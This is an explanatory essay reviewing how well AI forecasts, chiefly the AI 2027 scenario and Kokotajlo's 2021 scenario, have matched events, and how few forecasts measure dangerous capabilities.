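*AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a detailed scenario in which AI automates coding and then AI research during 2027. Because the scenario gives dates for many measurable quantities, the AI Futures Project can estimate how fast events are moving compared with it. If they moved at 75% of the scenario's pace, something it placed two years after publication would take 32 months.

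In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace overall. This figure is an average across categories, which the authors preferred because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. In August, the project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. At that pace, an event two years into the scenario would happen between three and ten months late, so the scenario's dates were somewhat too early but much closer than most experts' forecasts.

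Individual results varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best model scored 74.5%. It predicted that OpenAI's annualised revenue would reach $18 billion at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. Progress in METR's 80% horizon almost exactly matched the pace predicted by one version of the scenario's model, but was only 66% of the pace shown in the originally published graph, which contained an error. A reader could therefore judge the same forecast accurate or much too fast, depending on the comparison.

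AI's contribution to the speed of AI research is the most important quantity to track and the hardest to measure. In the August grading, it was well behind schedule, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of what it had been when the story began. In November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress by an amount the scenario did not reach until five months later. Three months of real progress are unlikely to explain the whole change, since the authors also had a new source of evidence and METR's estimate was very uncertain.

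The AI Futures Project pushed its forecast dates later during 2025. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reported that, in about three months, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecasters had a detailed model and followed the evidence closely, yet one quarter's results moved the date by more than a year.

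For biological weapons, the AI Futures Project judged the scenario on track because OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their risk levels. This grading has the same weakness as the AI Digest's question, since it didn't include any measurement of whether people could do more in a laboratory.

### Forecasts about persuasion and politics

No survey discussed here produced a result on persuasion, but an older scenario offers some evidence. In August 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, which described chatbots that write notes to themselves, work as agents and become everyday assistants. It also described large amounts of AI propaganda, with censorship and personalised feeds splitting the internet into separate ideological groups.

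Kokotajlo's technical predictions held up well, but his propaganda predictions mostly didn't. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that the propaganda part was "probably just wrong", though he was quite uncertain. People who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results, so outsiders can't tell whether those networks had a large or negligible effect.

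If the prediction did fail, a lack of persuasive skill may not have been the reason, since by 2026 models could beat champion debaters in text conversations. The scenario also assumed that governments, parties and technology companies would use AI to control opinion, and Kokotajlo thinks it misjudged how technology companies' politics would change. A forecaster can be right about when models will be able to persuade people and still predict the harm too early, because the harm also depends on someone using them to do it.

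In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds the same pattern in *AI 2027*. Its technical forecasts are roughly on track, but its prediction that China would bring its AI companies together under central control by mid-2026 did not come true. Nardo argues that extending a trend line works for forecasting capabilities but not politics or culture. The *AI 2027* team names public attention to AI as its biggest predictive error, and respondents to the AI Digest survey overestimated public concern too.

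Kokotajlo disputes a broader version of this criticism, that people who expect fast AI progress always expect the physical world to change too quickly. The 2021 scenario did overestimate how fast companies would build chip factories, but it didn't predict that self-driving cars or robots would be everywhere. It also underestimated chatbot use, predicting hundreds of millions of regular users when, by Kokotajlo's count, there are now billions. One scenario with a few physical predictions can't settle the matter, but it is a reason not to assume that every non-text forecast is too early.

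### How little of the record concerns danger

Across these surveys, only five questions with known results come close to measuring a dangerous skill: three OpenAI risk levels, a written virology test and the laboratory trial. Only the trial measured what people could do with a model's help, so there is just one case from which to estimate how often predictions about dangerous skills are too early.

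The shortage partly results from how people write forecasting questions. A good question needs an undisputed answer by a known date, and benchmark scores provide one at no extra cost. Answering whether AI will help beginners make a virus requires a $1.9 million trial. Even questions about AI research usually rely on tests such as RE-Bench, whose tasks, as Epoch AI notes, are much tidier than real research. Forecasters therefore get regular practice and feedback on predicting scores, but almost none on predicting harm from those scores.

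Many of the longer records also come from people grading themselves. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025. Publishing the misses makes this more useful than most yearly commentary, but a hit rate doesn't show whether the misses came from overestimating or underestimating the pace of progress. It also depends on how hard the questions were, since a cautious forecaster can get a high score by predicting only what already seems likely.

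Accuracy on easy questions may not carry over to the most important ones. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. A good record of forecasting benchmark scores is therefore a reason to trust someone's next forecast of a score, but it is weak evidence that their date for a dangerous capability is right. Parry and colleagues' respondents did forecast one practical skill, predicting 7% for a 2026 repeat of the laboratory trial, but nobody can score that forecast until someone runs the trial.
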